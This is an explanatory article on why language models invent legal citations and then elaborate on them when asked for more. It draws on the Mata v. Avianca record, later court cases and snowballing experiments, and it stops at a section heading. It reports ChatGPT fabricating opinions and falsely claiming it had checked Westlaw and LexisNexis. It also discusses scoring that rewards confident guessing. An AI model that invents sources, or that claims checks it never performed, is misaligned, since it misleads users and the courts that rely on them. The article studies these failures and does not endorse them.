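# Why language models add invented detail to fake legal cases when asked for more, and how human recall differs

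## How a language model comes to cite a case that does not exist

Large language models, the programs behind chat services such as ChatGPT, sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist. When the user asks for more about such a decision, the model should correct the mistake, but it often invents the facts of the dispute and the court's reasoning, and sometimes further decisions.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). A public tracker now lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026 (Demir, *Commit or Abstain?*, 2026).

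Hallucination is the usual term for a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported, such as a wrong date for a real event or a description of an event that never happened. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a thing or a detail, such as a case, a quotation or a docket number (the number a court assigns to a lawsuit). Elaboration is further invented detail about something the model has already fabricated. For example, if a model cites a fake case and then invents the judge's reasoning when asked for more, the case is a fabrication and the reasoning is elaboration.

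### Tokens, context and generation

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It produces them one at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Everything the model has in front of it at a given step is its context. For a context $x$ and a reply $y$ made of $n$ tokens, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

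$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 has probability 0.09. The model computes each token's probability from the user's question and the preceding tokens of the reply, without checking a law library. It favors a true continuation over a false one only to the extent that training has made the true one more probable.

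In a chat, the model's earlier replies become part of the context for the next one. If the user asks $x$, the model replies $y$, and the user follows up with $u$, the model samples its second reply $y'$ from $p(y' \mid x, y, u)$. If $y$ contained a fake case, the context now includes that case's name, court and year. The context labels each passage as the user's or the model's, but nothing in it marks the case as invented.

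*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes fabrication to the statistics of what a model learns and the way developers score it. It does not blame this word-by-word procedure, because any probability distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-word probabilities, and people also produce one word at a time. The procedure still affects what follows a fabrication, because the false text becomes part of the input for later words.

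### The parts of a case citation

American courts publish their opinions in series called reporters, and a citation is an address in one of them. A reporter covers a particular court or jurisdiction and runs in order of decision date, as Georgetown Law Library's *Citing Cases* explains. The template in Suffolk University's *Bluebook Guide for Law Students* is party name v. party name, volume, reporter, page, and then court and year in parentheses. An invented example:

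*Pellworth v. Gulfstar Airways, Inc.*, 913 F.2d 288 (5th Cir. 1990)

This citation refers to page 288 in volume 913 of the second series of the *Federal Reporter*, and to a 1990 decision of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit.

| Part | Example | Why a plausible entry is easy | What a true entry takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party names | Pellworth v. Gulfstar Airways, Inc. | A surname against a company suits almost any claim against an airline | These two parties fought a lawsuit that ended in a published opinion |
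| Volume | 913 | Any number up to 999 looks right for this series | That volume contains the opinion |
| Reporter | F.2d | The court and the decade nearly settle the choice | The opinion appeared in that series |
| Page | 288 | Any number up to a thousand or so looks right | The opinion begins on that page |
| Court | 5th Cir. | There are only thirteen federal appeals courts, and the user's question often points to one | That court decided the case |
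| Year | 1990 | The volume number narrows it to a year or two | The court ruled in that year |

Some parts of a citation follow patterns. Federal appeals court decisions appear in the *Federal Reporter*, and higher volume numbers go with later years. A model can learn these patterns from thousands of citations, so it can produce a fake citation whose parts agree with each other. But it can't work out the exact volume and page this way. Nothing about an airline dispute implies page 288, and the series has roughly a million pages. If the model didn't memorize the right pair of numbers during training, it will produce another pair that looks just as plausible.

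A model can also combine a plausible federal case name with the volume and page number of a different case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a model-generated citation to "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)". The case at 995 F.2d 348 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Someone who checks only that a case exists at that volume and page will miss the error.

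*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested how well models recall full citations from memory. It turned 1,000 real US opinions into research questions and asked 21 models, without search, to name the authorities each court had cited. Scoring required the exact volume, reporter and page. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 out of 100. For 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers still contained a specific citation or case; for GPT-5-mini, the figure was 89%.

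Those numbers overstate fabrication, because a real and relevant case counts as a miss if the court happened not to cite it, and because the prompt told the models to list citations directly. Liu and colleagues came closer to measuring fabrication. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting prompts and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases. A drafting prompt lets the model choose which cases to cite, which is much easier than recovering one particular court's list. The share of citations that were fake or mismatched fell from about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

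### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues divide their explanation by the two stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to an enormous body of text so that it assigns high probability to similar text. Kalai and colleagues ask what errors would follow even if every sentence in the training text were true.

Their argument compares producing statements with the easier job of sorting them into valid and erroneous. Any model doubles as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. In the version without prompts, the paper proves that

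$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that contains an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is the sorter's error rate on a test set that is half valid statements and half errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ count the possible valid and erroneous statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and is normally small after pretraining. If the model is asked for a person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.005. If the sorter is wrong 30% of the time and $\delta$ is near zero, at least 59% of the output is wrong.

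The sorter does well on spelling, which follows rules, but it can't tell whether a birthday is right if the training text never mentioned it, because all 365 dates are equally plausible. For arbitrary facts like these, the paper derives a simpler lower bound on the hallucination rate after pretraining, which should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the probability of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once so far. If many facts appear only once, the training text probably missed many others altogether.

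A volume and page number are much like a birthday, at least for an obscure decision that one or two documents mention. The comparison fits famous cases less well. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) concede a similar point about books and articles in the later version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. References to these recur in many places, so few should appear only once, yet models often invent them. They suggest that the network stores titles less well than a database would. The birthday model also assumes that each question has one true answer, but a lawyer may ask for a case supporting a proposition that no court has ever accepted. Any citation offered in support is then wrong, and the only valid reply is that none can be found.

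The floor applies only to models straight out of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so later training could in principle remove the problem. They attribute its persistence to scoring, because most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know".

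Suppose a model is asked for 100 citations, has a 30% chance of getting each one right, and earns one point per correct answer. If it always guesses, it scores 30 on average and produces about 70 false citations. If it always abstains, it scores zero. Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing has the higher average score even when the chance of being right is small. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If each wrong answer loses a point, the guessing model averages 30 − 70 = −40, so abstaining scores better. In general, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ makes a guess worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$, so the threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

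Real models show the same trade. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports these results:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate than the other model, but with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the other model would score −4. Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

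The 2026 version adds an experiment in which four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who picks models by accuracy would reject that safeguard. This is good evidence that the incentive to guess exists, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in released models comes from that incentive. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

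### Helpfulness, "show me more" and web search

Developers also train chat models on human preferences. People compare replies to the same request, a separate reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and further training makes the chat model more likely to give replies that the reward model scores highly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward that favours length and confidence over accuracy pushes a model towards detailed fabrications.

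This pressure should be strongest when a user makes a request such as "show me more", which implies that there is more to show. Three paragraphs on the court's reasoning look like a complete answer, and a rater who doesn't open a legal database can't tell that the opinion is fictional. "I can't find this case" looks like a failure to do what the user asked. However, Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which preference training reduced hallucinations, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank expressing uncertainty above giving a confident answer that may be wrong.

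Instructions can make a model somewhat more likely to abstain instead of answering. Chen and colleagues added a line telling three open models not to guess at citations and to state when they could not verify one. Llama-3.1-8B then abstained on 37% of questions and Qwen3-14B on 30%, but Mistral-7B on under 2%. Correct citations stayed near zero for all three, so the instruction changed how the models handled missing knowledge but did not supply that knowledge. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether ten fairly small models leaned towards answering or abstaining before the first token of the reply. On average, they leaned towards answering for 27% of unanswerable questions.

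Without web search, a language model has only its context and its parameters, the numbers set by training. It has no separate copy of the *Federal Reporter* to consult, and a second request for the opinion runs the same computation on a longer text. A model with a search tool can look up the case name, and the results enter its context, where they can make the true page number, or a statement that no such case exists, the most likely thing to write next. Even with search, Kalai and colleagues note, right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess when the results are inconclusive.

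### Two separate questions

Why a model cites a fake case and why it then adds detail to it are separate questions. A model might seldom invent a case unprompted and still write a full opinion for any fake name that a user supplies. Missing knowledge and the reward for guessing explain much of the first citation. They probably also contribute to the elaboration, since the model has no text of the opinion to draw on and "I don't know" earns no more reward on the second request than on the first.

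But by the second request, the context includes the model's own claim that the case exists. Declining to answer is no longer enough, because an honest answer has to retract that claim. The false claim may itself make further false claims more likely, an effect called snowballing. To test this, researchers have to compare what a model produces after its own error with what the same model produces when the error is absent.

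## Mata v. Avianca: a fake opinion written on request

Roberto Mata alleged that a metal serving cart struck his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York in August 2019. In January 2023 the airline asked a federal judge to dismiss his suit because he had brought it too late. The Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue, so Mata's lawyers needed to argue that this period had been paused, or "tolled". Avianca had filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and a US bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company (the "automatic stay"). The lawyers argued that the stay had also tolled the two-year limit.

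Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practiced for about thirty years in New York's state courts and did not know this area of law. He could not search federal cases properly in Fastcase, his firm's legal database, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading any of the cases it cited.

What followed is unusually well documented. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* of June 22, 2023, quotes the main prompts and lists the defects in the opinions that ChatGPT produced. Schwartz attached a printout of his chat to a sworn declaration, and his lawyers, Maulsby, Minkoff and Alger (2023), described the chat with page references in their *Memorandum of Law*. Their choice of passages favors their argument that ChatGPT misled Schwartz, but the judge had the same printout.

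### From an argument to a list of cases

Schwartz first asked ChatGPT for one side's argument, telling it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" under the convention. At the sanctions hearing, according to Inner City Press's live notes, Castel asked him whether he had asked what the law was or only for a case to support him. ChatGPT's first reply cited no cases. It described the treaty and the automatic stay in general terms, said the answer depended on the law of the country hearing the suit, and concluded that bankruptcy does toll the limit. Castel points out that even the caveat about local law was doubtful, since courts have generally read the convention as seeking one uniform limit across its member countries.

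The fabrication began when Schwartz next asked ChatGPT to "provide case law in support". ChatGPT replied that several US courts had ruled this way, then gave three cases, each with a citation, a summary and long quotations that helped Mata's side. Some of the wording came from earlier in the conversation. For example, ChatGPT wrote that the time limit was tolled "pursuant to" the convention, the phrase Schwartz had used in his first prompt but replaced with "under" in his second. The courts and their rulings were new, and they turned a general claim about the law into a claim about particular decisions.

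Avianca's lawyers told the judge that Mata's side had cited no existing authority for tolling by bankruptcy. If they were right, ChatGPT should have replied that there was none. Schwartz worded his other prompts as if such rulings existed, which left little room for that reply. He typed "show me specific holdings in federal cases" (a holding is a court's ruling on the legal point it had to decide) and "show me more cases", and he asked for cases where the convention "allowed tolling". Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

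Six of the fake cases reached the court: *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, *Shaboon v. Egyptair*, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*, *Estate of Durden v. KLM* and *Miller v. United Airlines*. ChatGPT also gave Schwartz some real cases. He testified that he found two of its cases on Fastcase, which may have made the rest look more trustworthy. Castel's order does not match each fake case to the prompt that first produced it.

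### The request for the opinion itself

Schwartz also asked for the text of the cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing* (2023), a post on a law professors' blog, quotes one request: "Can you show me the courts opinion in Varghese v China Southern Airlines". ChatGPT's reply began "Certainly!" and offered a "brief excerpt" from an opinion of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. According to the page references in the memorandum, this reply is on page 12 of the printout, followed by excerpts from *Zicherman* on page 13 and *Miller* on page 14. Weiser and Schweber's *The ChatGPT Lawyer Explains Himself* (2023) reports the same cheerful tone elsewhere in the chat, including an "I hope that helps!"

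There was no real opinion for ChatGPT to excerpt. The conversation already contained a case name and the proposition that bankruptcy tolls the time limit. The new reply kept these and, according to Schwartz's declaration, added a case caption, legal analysis and internal citations. The memorandum quotes ChatGPT as dating *Varghese* to 2009, but the brief has 2019, which fits volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*'s third series. Either ChatGPT's output was inconsistent or the lawyers miscopied it.

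The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, reproduces the passage of *Varghese* that Schwartz put in the March 1 brief. In it, the fictitious appeals judges recount the argument that the time limit was tolled while the bankruptcy case was pending, and then write "We agree." Schwartz had told ChatGPT to argue this point, and it gave him an invented federal appeals court ruling in favor of it.

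The word "excerpt" probably helped as well, because an excerpt implies a longer original. Schwartz wrote in his declaration that he should have been more skeptical when he did not get the full case, but that he had thought the program was picking out the relevant language. Before the lawyers filed copies of the cases in April, he looked for the full *Varghese* decision and couldn't find it. He told the judge he had assumed that ChatGPT was getting the case from somewhere, and that it might be unpublished or hard to access.

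### Back to ChatGPT in April

On March 15 Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not locate most of the cases. Castel searched too and could not find several of them. On April 11 and 12 he ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. Schwartz printed two from Fastcase and asked ChatGPT for copies of six others. He got what looked like partial versions and attached them to an affidavit that LoDuca signed on April 25. The affidavit described the texts as "only what is made available by online database", without naming the database. Willison noticed that five of the attachments were scanned screenshots of ChatGPT, with the down arrow from its interface visible.

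The *Varghese* opinion that Castel criticized therefore came from a second round of requests, weeks after the first excerpt. His order does not quote the April prompts or establish whether Schwartz typed them into the old conversation. If he did, ChatGPT could have had the earlier excerpts in its context, whereas in a new conversation it would have had only the names and citations he typed in, plus whatever it had learned in training.

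### What was wrong with *Varghese*

At a glance, the document looks like an appeals court decision. It has a caption, a docket number in the right format and a panel of three judges, with Adalberto Jordan named as its author. Jordan and Robin Rosenbaum do sit on the Eleventh Circuit, but the third judge, Patrick Higginbotham, belongs to the Fifth. Maulsby and colleagues argued that this need not have alarmed a reader, because appeals courts sometimes borrow judges from each other and ChatGPT had put an asterisk, the sign of a visiting judge, beside Higginbotham's name.

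The docket number, 18-13694, belongs to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. The Eleventh Circuit's clerk confirmed that no party called Varghese had appeared in that court since it began electronic filing in 2010. The number looks plausible because a case decided in 2019 could have a docket number beginning with 18.

The story becomes inconsistent over a longer stretch of text. It starts with Susan Varghese, who is suing over the wrongful death of George Scaria Varghese. It then describes the claims of Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight from Bangkok to New York via Guangzhou. Only the surname stays the same, and the case name had already fixed it.

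The account of the bankruptcy is also inconsistent. The plaintiff files under Chapter 7, which liquidates a debtor's assets, as a tactical response to the district court's dismissal of his complaint. Later he is in Chapter 13, which sets up a repayment plan, and the text doesn't explain the switch. Neither filing would excuse his late suit. The automatic stay halts suits against the bankrupt party, so it would not have stopped him from suing an airline, and a bankruptcy that began after the dismissal can't explain why he had sued late. The airline has filed for bankruptcy in China, which also triggers a stay. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". The text also mentions arbitration abruptly, leaves many quotation marks unpaired, and stops without a conclusion.

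A model that produces one likely token after another could write an opinion like this, in which each sentence resembles those in real opinions but the facts become inconsistent. The model probably still had access to the earlier facts. If it wrote the opinion in a single reply, the passage about Susan Varghese was already in the context when it introduced Anish. Having that passage in the context made a consistent continuation more likely but didn't guarantee it. The exhibit may instead join text from separate replies, each with its own plaintiff. The court's findings don't settle which happened.

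### The authorities inside the fake opinion

*Varghese* also cites other decisions, as any appeals court opinion would. Castel checked them and found six that do not exist as cited. The table lists each one beside what he found at the cited volume and page.

| Case cited in *Varghese* | Volume and page | What is actually there |
|---|---|---|
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.* (11th Cir. 1984) | 738 F.2d 1153 | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* (11th Cir. 1984) |
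| *Gen. Wire Spring Co. v. O'Neal Steel* (5th Cir. 1977) | 556 F.2d 713 | *United States v. Clerkley* (4th Cir. 1977) |
| *Hyatt v. N. Cent. Airlines* (11th Cir. 1996) | 92 F.3d 1074 | Two brief Eleventh Circuit orders in other cases |
| *Zaunbrecher v. Transocean* (11th Cir. 2014) | 772 F.3d 1278 | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life* (11th Cir. 2014) |
| *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines* (11th Cir. 2008) | 516 F.3d 1237 | *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States* (11th Cir. 2008) |
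| *In re BDC 56 LLC* (Bankr. D.N.H. 2005) | 330 B.R. 466 | *In re 652 West 160th LLC* (Bankr. S.D.N.Y. 2005) |

Castel gives a date for the real case in five of the six rows, and the fake citation has the correct year in all five, which is easy to explain because volume numbers rise with time. The fake citation also has the correct court in four rows. This is more surprising, since a volume of the *Federal Reporter* contains decisions from many circuits. The model may have partly memorized the volume and page numbers of real Eleventh Circuit cases and attached the wrong names to them. Or it may have learned that high page numbers tend to go with that court, as all four citations are to pages past 1,000. Six citations are too few to tell which explanation is right.

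*Varghese* also cites six real cases with correct names and reporter citations, but they do not contain the quoted words or support the points they are cited for. *In re Rimstat*, for example, is about sanctions for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss the bankruptcy stay. The Supreme Court's decision in *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tsui Yuan Tseng* does not contain the passage on the purpose of the Montreal Convention that the fake opinion attributes to it. A reader who looked up only these six citations would have found that all the cases exist.

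### *Zicherman*, a fake case inside a fake case

One of the six, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, shares its name with a real Supreme Court decision, 516 U.S. 217 (1996). The real case concerned the Warsaw Convention, the treaty that preceded the Montreal Convention. The Court held that relatives could not recover damages for the loss of a dead passenger's companionship, and it did not discuss the bankruptcy stay.

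The fake *Zicherman* citation has the same volume number as the real one, 516, but a different reporter. *In re BDC 56 LLC* follows the same pattern. The real decision of that name is at 330 F.3d 111, and the fake citation is to 330 B.R. 466, in a series for bankruptcy courts. These reporters run to hundreds of volumes, so two matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The model seems to have retained each case's name and volume but got the reporter wrong. In the fake *Zicherman* citation, the court and year fit the wrong reporter, because volume 516 of F.3d does contain Eleventh Circuit decisions from 2008. Once "516 F.3d" was in the context, "11th Cir. 2008" was a better continuation than the real case's court and year.

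The surrounding sentence may also have pushed the model towards the wrong reporter. In the passage from *Varghese* that Avianca's lawyers quoted in their reply, the judges write that "we" have previously held that the automatic stay may toll the Warsaw Convention's time limit, and then cite *Zicherman*. An Eleventh Circuit judge who writes "we have previously held" has to cite an earlier Eleventh Circuit case, not a Supreme Court one. This is an inference from the text, since nobody recorded the model's probabilities, but it would explain why the model gave a real airline case a false court, date and holding.

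Schwartz took his quotations from ChatGPT's excerpts, so he probably got the name *Zicherman* from *Varghese*. When he asked about it, ChatGPT supplied a "brief excerpt" of the opinion, which until then had existed only as a citation supporting an invented ruling.

Avianca's lawyers found a Supreme Court case named *Zicherman*. They told the judge that it had started in New York, gone up through the Second Circuit and did not address the time limit. On April 12 Castel added the *Zicherman* decision cited in *Varghese* to the list of decisions that LoDuca had to produce. LoDuca's affidavit of April 25 said he had been "unable to locate" the case, which "was cited by the Court in Varghese". The lawyers were thus telling the judge that *Varghese*, a fake opinion they attached as genuine, relied on a decision they could not find. Castel noted that they did not explain how a case with a *Federal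 Reporter* citation could be missing. They did not attach the excerpt that ChatGPT had already produced.

### *Petersen* and *Miller*

The fake *Petersen v. Iran Air* quotes itself to support a conclusion about which courts may hear the dispute. It cites the quotation to page 126 of the volume in which the opinion supposedly begins on page 121. A judge could hardly do this, because an opinion has no page numbers in a reporter while the judge is still writing it. A language model can easily make this mistake, because a sentence of legal doctrine usually ends with a citation and the model's context already contained one on the right subject.

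*Petersen* is presented as a decision of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., but it discusses the powers of "the state courts of Washington", apparently confusing the capital with the state. Its volume and page numbers belong to a real decision from the same court and year, *United States v. ISS Marine Services* (2012). Liu and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in a later model's citation. The overlap with *ISS Marine Services* doesn't prove that the model had memorized that citation, since a guessed page will sometimes be the first page of a real opinion.

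*Miller v. United Airlines* is two paragraphs long and breaks off at the title of a statute. It concerns the real 1991 crash of United Airlines Flight 585. The fake opinion applies the Warsaw Convention, a treaty on international flights, but Flight 585 was a domestic flight from Denver to Colorado Springs. The opinion also gives December 4, 1992 as the date United filed for bankruptcy. Castel found no public record of a filing around that time, though the airline did file ten years later. Schwartz had asked for an airline in bankruptcy and a claim under an aviation treaty, and the text includes both, whether or not they fit the crash. It also lists Alberto R. Gonzales, the name of a former US Attorney General, as one of United's lawyers.

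The court listed similar deficiencies in *Shaboon*, *Martinez* and *Durden* without describing them in detail. It fined Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm a total of $5,000. It also ordered the lawyers to write to each real judge whose name ChatGPT had put on a fake opinion and to enclose a copy of that opinion.

### "Is varghese a real case"

The last part of the exchange survives in phone screenshots that Schwartz (2023) attached to his *Affidavit* of May 24 and Willison transcribed. Schwartz asked, "Is varghese a real case", and ChatGPT's reply was yes, with the citation repeated in full. He then asked, "What is your source". The reply contained an apology for "the confusion earlier" and a statement that, "upon double-checking", the case "does indeed exist" on the databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. When he asked whether the other cases were fake, the reply was that they too were real and available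 there.

At this step ChatGPT invented support for the case instead of more law. It described a check that had never taken place and named two databases that supposedly held the case. It repeated the citation unchanged. The apology seems to be a stock phrase, because in the screenshots the previous reply had simply confirmed that the case was real. Schwartz had given ChatGPT two direct chances to retract *Varghese*, and each time it made a firmer claim. A later section discusses why models confirm their own inventions.

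The timing of his question is disputed. The May affidavit gave no date but stated that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content". Castel thought this strongly suggested that Schwartz had asked before at least one of the two filings with fake cases. In his declaration of June 6, Schwartz said he had asked only after Castel's order of May 4, which threatened sanctions and reported that six of the cases appeared to be bogus. He said that by then he suspected *Varghese* was fake, and that the reply confirmed to him that ChatGPT was unreliable.

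His lawyers' memorandum, filed the same day, contains both versions. According to its account of the facts, Schwartz questioned ChatGPT after May 4, when he already knew that the case did not exist, to show how far it would go to mislead him. According to its legal argument, ChatGPT assured him that the cases were real, and he saw no need to doubt it "at the time". Castel called the explanations "shifting and contradictory" and counted them as evidence of bad faith.

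If the June account is right, both filings were already before the court when ChatGPT gave its assurance, so the assurance can't have caused either one. The popular story that a lawyer checked with ChatGPT and then filed would be wrong about the order. On either account, though, ChatGPT's replies described a fake case as real. The date does matter for anyone treating the whole exchange as one experiment, because OpenAI may have changed the model between February and May. The screenshots are titled "Tolling Montreal Convention Statute", which suggests that Schwartz asked within a conversation about tolling. If so, the model's context may have included its own earlier claims about the cases.

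### Willison's attempt to repeat it

On May 27, 2023, before the chat printout was public, Willison tried to get ChatGPT to do the same thing. He had no trouble believing that it could invent a citation, but he found it "surprisingly difficult" to get it to expand the *Varghese* citation into a full description without obvious warnings in the text, even with the older ChatGPT 3.5. One prompt, which asked for a complete summary of the case and gave its full citation, worked some of the time. At other times, ChatGPT apologized that it "couldn't find any information or details about the case".

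This led him to suspect the lawyers. He wrote that the first citations were perhaps an innocent mistake and the full opinions a deliberate attempt to cover for it. The printout that Schwartz filed ten days later weakens this theory, because it shows ChatGPT answering plain requests for the opinions with "Certainly!" and an excerpt, apparently without elaborate coaxing. Castel did find bad faith, but mainly because the lawyers had ignored warnings and made misleading statements to him, not because they had tricked ChatGPT into forging decisions. The court's findings do not give the prompts for the longer versions filed in April, so Willison's question remains partly open for those.

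Willison's test is still evidence against the claim that a model must keep elaborating once a fake case has come up. The same prompt sometimes produced a fake summary and sometimes something close to the right answer, so by late May ChatGPT could decline. Its wording was still misleading, because "couldn't find" implies a search. Willison did not report how many times he tried the prompt or how often ChatGPT declined, so his test gives no rate.

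Schwartz may have got excerpts more easily for several reasons. Willison suggested that the model might have changed in the three months since the original research. Chance could also have played a part, since the same prompt can produce different replies. The most interesting difference is that the user supplies the case name and citation in Willison's published prompt, whereas in Schwartz's conversation ChatGPT had already offered cases as real authority for the tolling argument. If snowballing is a real effect, Schwartz's conversation should have produced elaboration more readily, as it apparently did. But too many things differed at once to attribute the result to context.

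### Later court records

Court records since *Mata* rarely preserve this much of a chat. *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute, most closely parallels the April filing in *Mata*. *Beyond the Mirage*, a New York State Bar Association article, reports that opposing counsel identified 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations in the defendant's papers. After the court ordered the defendant's lawyer to explain why it should not impose sanctions, the lawyer presented more false citations in both the response and a new brief.

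According to the article, the lawyer's repeated filings still contained false citations after a direct challenge from the court. A model may have been elaborating on its own earlier inventions, or the lawyer may have started a fresh search each time and received new fakes. The article doesn't include any prompts that would show which happened.

In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court dealt with invented evidence in *State v. Sandoval*, an appeal against a murder conviction. The defense lawyer, Stephen Aarons, had used ChatGPT to prepare his main brief. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), the court's order listed four "wholly fabricated witnesses", two of them police officers. The court also found that the brief attributed false testimony to real people, including claims that the defendant had made threats, and misrepresented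 two of its own decisions. It held Aarons in contempt, fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board.

Unlike in *Mata*, ChatGPT had source material here. Aarons told the justices that he had given it a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The transcript should have supplied the witnesses and testimony that a trial summary needs. The brief nevertheless included details that the court described as fictional, such as a shooter in dark pants and a white shirt. Providing a source evidently did not prevent fabrication, though the published accounts don't establish how much of the transcript ChatGPT processed.

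Aarons's testimony shows roughly what he first asked for, but neither account gives his exact prompts or ChatGPT's replies. The false testimony may have been in the first summary or appeared later, when he asked ChatGPT to turn the summary into a brief or to strengthen a particular point. *Sandoval* would be a case of elaboration like *Varghese* only if the false testimony came later, because testimony already in the first summary would be ordinary fabrication, produced before he asked for more.

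## Experiments on how one false statement leads to the next

Nobody can rerun the *Mata* conversation without the first fake citation, but a similar test works on simpler questions. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) used one to introduce the idea of snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They got a model to give a wrong answer, collected the false claims it made to support that answer, and asked the same model about each claim in a new session that didn't include the wrong answer. If the model rejects a claim there, it can't have made the claim only because it lacked the knowledge.

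They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. Within a set the correct answer never changes, so a model that gets it wrong has to support its answer with something false:

- Is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The answer is always yes, and a model that answers no will offer false factors.
- Did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? The answer is always no, and a model that answers yes will name a senator and get the state or the college wrong.
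- Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveler get from one city to another? The answer is always no, and a model that answers yes will include a flight that isn't on the list.

ChatGPT began 98.40% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and GPT-4 began 95.67% of its answers that way. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that this is too little to test whether a large number is prime or to trace a route through a large enough map. The model therefore gives its answer before it has done the computation the question needs. Every later token depends on that first word, and the most likely continuation after "No" is a reason for "No".

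When asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 answered no and gave the factorization 13 × 745. But 13 × 745 is 9685, and 9677 is prime. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: own false claims rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: own false claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 410 of 500 | 396 of 410 | 442 of 500 | 417 of 442 |
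| Primes | 339 of 500 | 125 of 339 | 374 of 500 | 346 of 374 |
| Senators | 153 of 500 | 98 of 153 | 435 of 500 | 323 of 435 |

Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. (The paper reports 68.6% for ChatGPT on senators, but 98 of 153 is 64%, so one of those figures is wrong. The discrepancy changes the average by less than two points.) ChatGPT's rate ranged from 37% on primes to 97% on flights. Weak arithmetic probably contributed a lot to its false factors, and would have produced errors anyway. The flight questions provide the most convincing evidence, because the full list of flights was in the prompt both times.

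A weakness of the test is that the correct reply to the follow-up about a false claim was always no, and the paper doesn't report how often the models rejected true claims. A model that tends to answer no would appear to know more than it does. But this tendency can't explain the whole result, because GPT-4 and ChatGPT both initially answered yes far too often to the flight questions.

### Reasoning first, and more randomness

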